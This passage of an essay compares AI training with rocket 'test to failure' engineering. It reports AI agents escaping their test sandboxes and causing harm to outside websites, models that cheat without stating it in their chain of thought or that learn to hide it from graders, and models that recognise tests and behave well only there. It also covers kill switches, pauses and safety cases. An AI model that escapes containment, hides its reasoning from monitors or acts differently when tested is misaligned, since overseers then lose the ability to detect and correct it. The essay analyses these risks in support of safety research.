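SpaceX's water-cooled plate has to withstand roughly the same exhaust on every launch, while a sandbox has to contain each new model, and a more capable model may find gaps that earlier ones missed. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack its own sandboxes to find those gaps first.

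AI developers also have something like a flight termination system. By November OpenAI could stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, IT之家 reports. Deciding to give the order takes longer, and an agent could do a great deal in the meantime. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem coming to light, and its staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work.

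These failures were recoverable, and both companies changed their practices as a result, which is how test to failure should work. But the owners of the websites and the police in Philadelphia had not agreed to take part. In 2026, AI companies did not keep the damage caused by agents with access to tools inside their own programmes.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and Anthropic now runs all internal evaluations of its agents without it. If the isolation holds, the tests will be safer but less realistic, because customers want agents that can use the internet. A fault that appears only online may then go unnoticed until employees or the public start using the model.

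### Reading a failure

Investigators of the CRS-7 loss had less than a second of data on the failure and did not have the broken strut to examine. AI developers can have much more evidence, because they can store every word an agent wrote and every action it took. They also still have the model, unchanged by the failure, and can run it through the same situation thousands of times.

A complete record does not always explain what happened, though. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can catch a model that writes there that it intends to cheat, but a model may cheat without stating its intention. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

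Training can also make the chain of thought a less reliable record of what the model did. If the grader sees the chain of thought and penalizes suspicious passages, the model may learn to leave them out and still cheat. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's advice that automated graders should not see the chain of thought and that developers should keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter later.

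Kokotajlo sees a huge difference between AI and other engineering in that an advanced model might recognize when it is being tested and behave differently in real use. Nobody worries that a rocket will do this. He compares it to capsule software that runs differently whenever astronauts are aboard, in a way that no human can inspect.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, 300 tests have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault at least once. Now suppose it recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only 0.1 percent of tests, and 300 tests have a 26 percent chance of exposing the fault. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, running more tests will not expose the fault.

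OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level above which work has to stop. Some researchers hope to get round this problem through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay replied that a company that found something alarming inside a model would carry on anyway, because otherwise a competitor would catch up.

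AI developers can therefore diagnose many ordinary failures better than rocket engineers can, but they are at a disadvantage when a model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested.

### Whether weaker models resemble stronger ones

SpaceX could not learn about reentry from 150-metre hops. AI developers face a similar question about how much they can learn about a stronger model from a weaker one, and the 2026 incidents provide evidence both ways.

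Anthropic blamed its July incidents on two faults that it had already described in system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' test results. Weaker systems had therefore shown the problem in advance, as Marks would expect, but the warning did not prevent the incidents. NASA likewise knew about the burned O-rings years before Challenger, so a company that learns of a fault from earlier models still has to act on it.

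A small update can make a model worse in some respects. GPT-6.1 Astra, an update within the same family, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and on staying within its instructions. OpenAI caught this in internal tests, so testing worked in this case, but the problem would have been harder to catch in a model that could recognise the tests.

Kokotajlo gives other reasons to expect differences. Developers tend to combine many changes that they tested separately, as SpaceX did with Version 3 of Starship. A system that runs a company's entire research programme will also encounter arguments and situations that no test included, which may change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, likewise warns of complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

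Trials on weaker systems are useful when successive models are similar and the fault is one that a model does not hide. Nobody has a test result for a system that could take over, so each side relies on its own view of how quickly the resemblance to weaker systems fades.

### Time between tries

In early 2021, SpaceX flew its Starship prototypes too quickly to redesign the next ship between flights. AI companies work at a similar pace. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment again about two months after the Hugging Face attack, before the company had closed all the gaps.

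AI companies pause work when they think it necessary. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release for two weeks in the summer, then paused work on its most capable models for 11 days in September. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. These pauses were far shorter than those that followed Starship's first flight and the Challenger accident.

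Competition discourages longer pauses. OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks a company might be willing to pause for a month, but not for a year, if its competitors kept going.

AI companies have enough money and time to try again after an ordinary failure, but whether they take long enough to understand the failure depends partly on their competitors.

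### Safety cases before training

In September OpenAI proposed something close to analysis-first development. It wrote that companies should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

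OpenAI's proposal would apply the idea during training, because the 2026 incidents happened before the models involved were released to the public. The initial guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use by employees or customers. They call for containment, training that does not reward loopholes, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

The company calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Boeing's analysts could predict when an SLS tank would break because they had well-tested theories of how metal bends. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model's behaviour will change with more training. So a safety case for a training run depends more on evidence about containment and monitoring than on predictions about the model.

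In November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Before crossing each threshold, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with their ability to monitor a model reliably. To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits, whereas a rocket company cannot legally launch without a licence from the FAA.

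OpenAI treats fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, as unsuitable for trial and error. The company wrote that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

### Which failures meet the conditions

Whether AI training meets the conditions for test to failure depends on the kind of failure.

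| Condition | Fault that stays inside the company | Fault that reaches outsiders | Loss of control that nobody can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is cheap enough to lose | Met for small trials, partly met for the largest runs | Partly met | Not met |
| Only the developer bears the loss | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Damage stays contained | Met while the isolation holds | Not met in 2026 | Not met |
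| Developers can find the cause | Partly met, and disputed for models that recognise tests | Partly met | Not met, because the answer comes too late |
| Tests resemble real use | Partly met | Partly met | Disputed |
| There is time and money for another try | Met, though competition shortens the time | Partly met | Not met |

For an irreversible loss of control, five of the six answers follow from the definition. Evidence bears only on how closely earlier tests resemble the real attempt, and Yudkowsky and Marks disagree about that.

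AI companies could collect some of that evidence now. Before a large run, a company could use its small runs to predict how often the new model will deceive users or exceed its permissions, publish the prediction, and then measure the result. If the predictions kept coming true as models grew more capable, that would support Marks's position, and frequent misses would support Yudkowsky's. Even a perfect record could narrow the disagreement but not settle it, because it would come only from models that could not have taken over.
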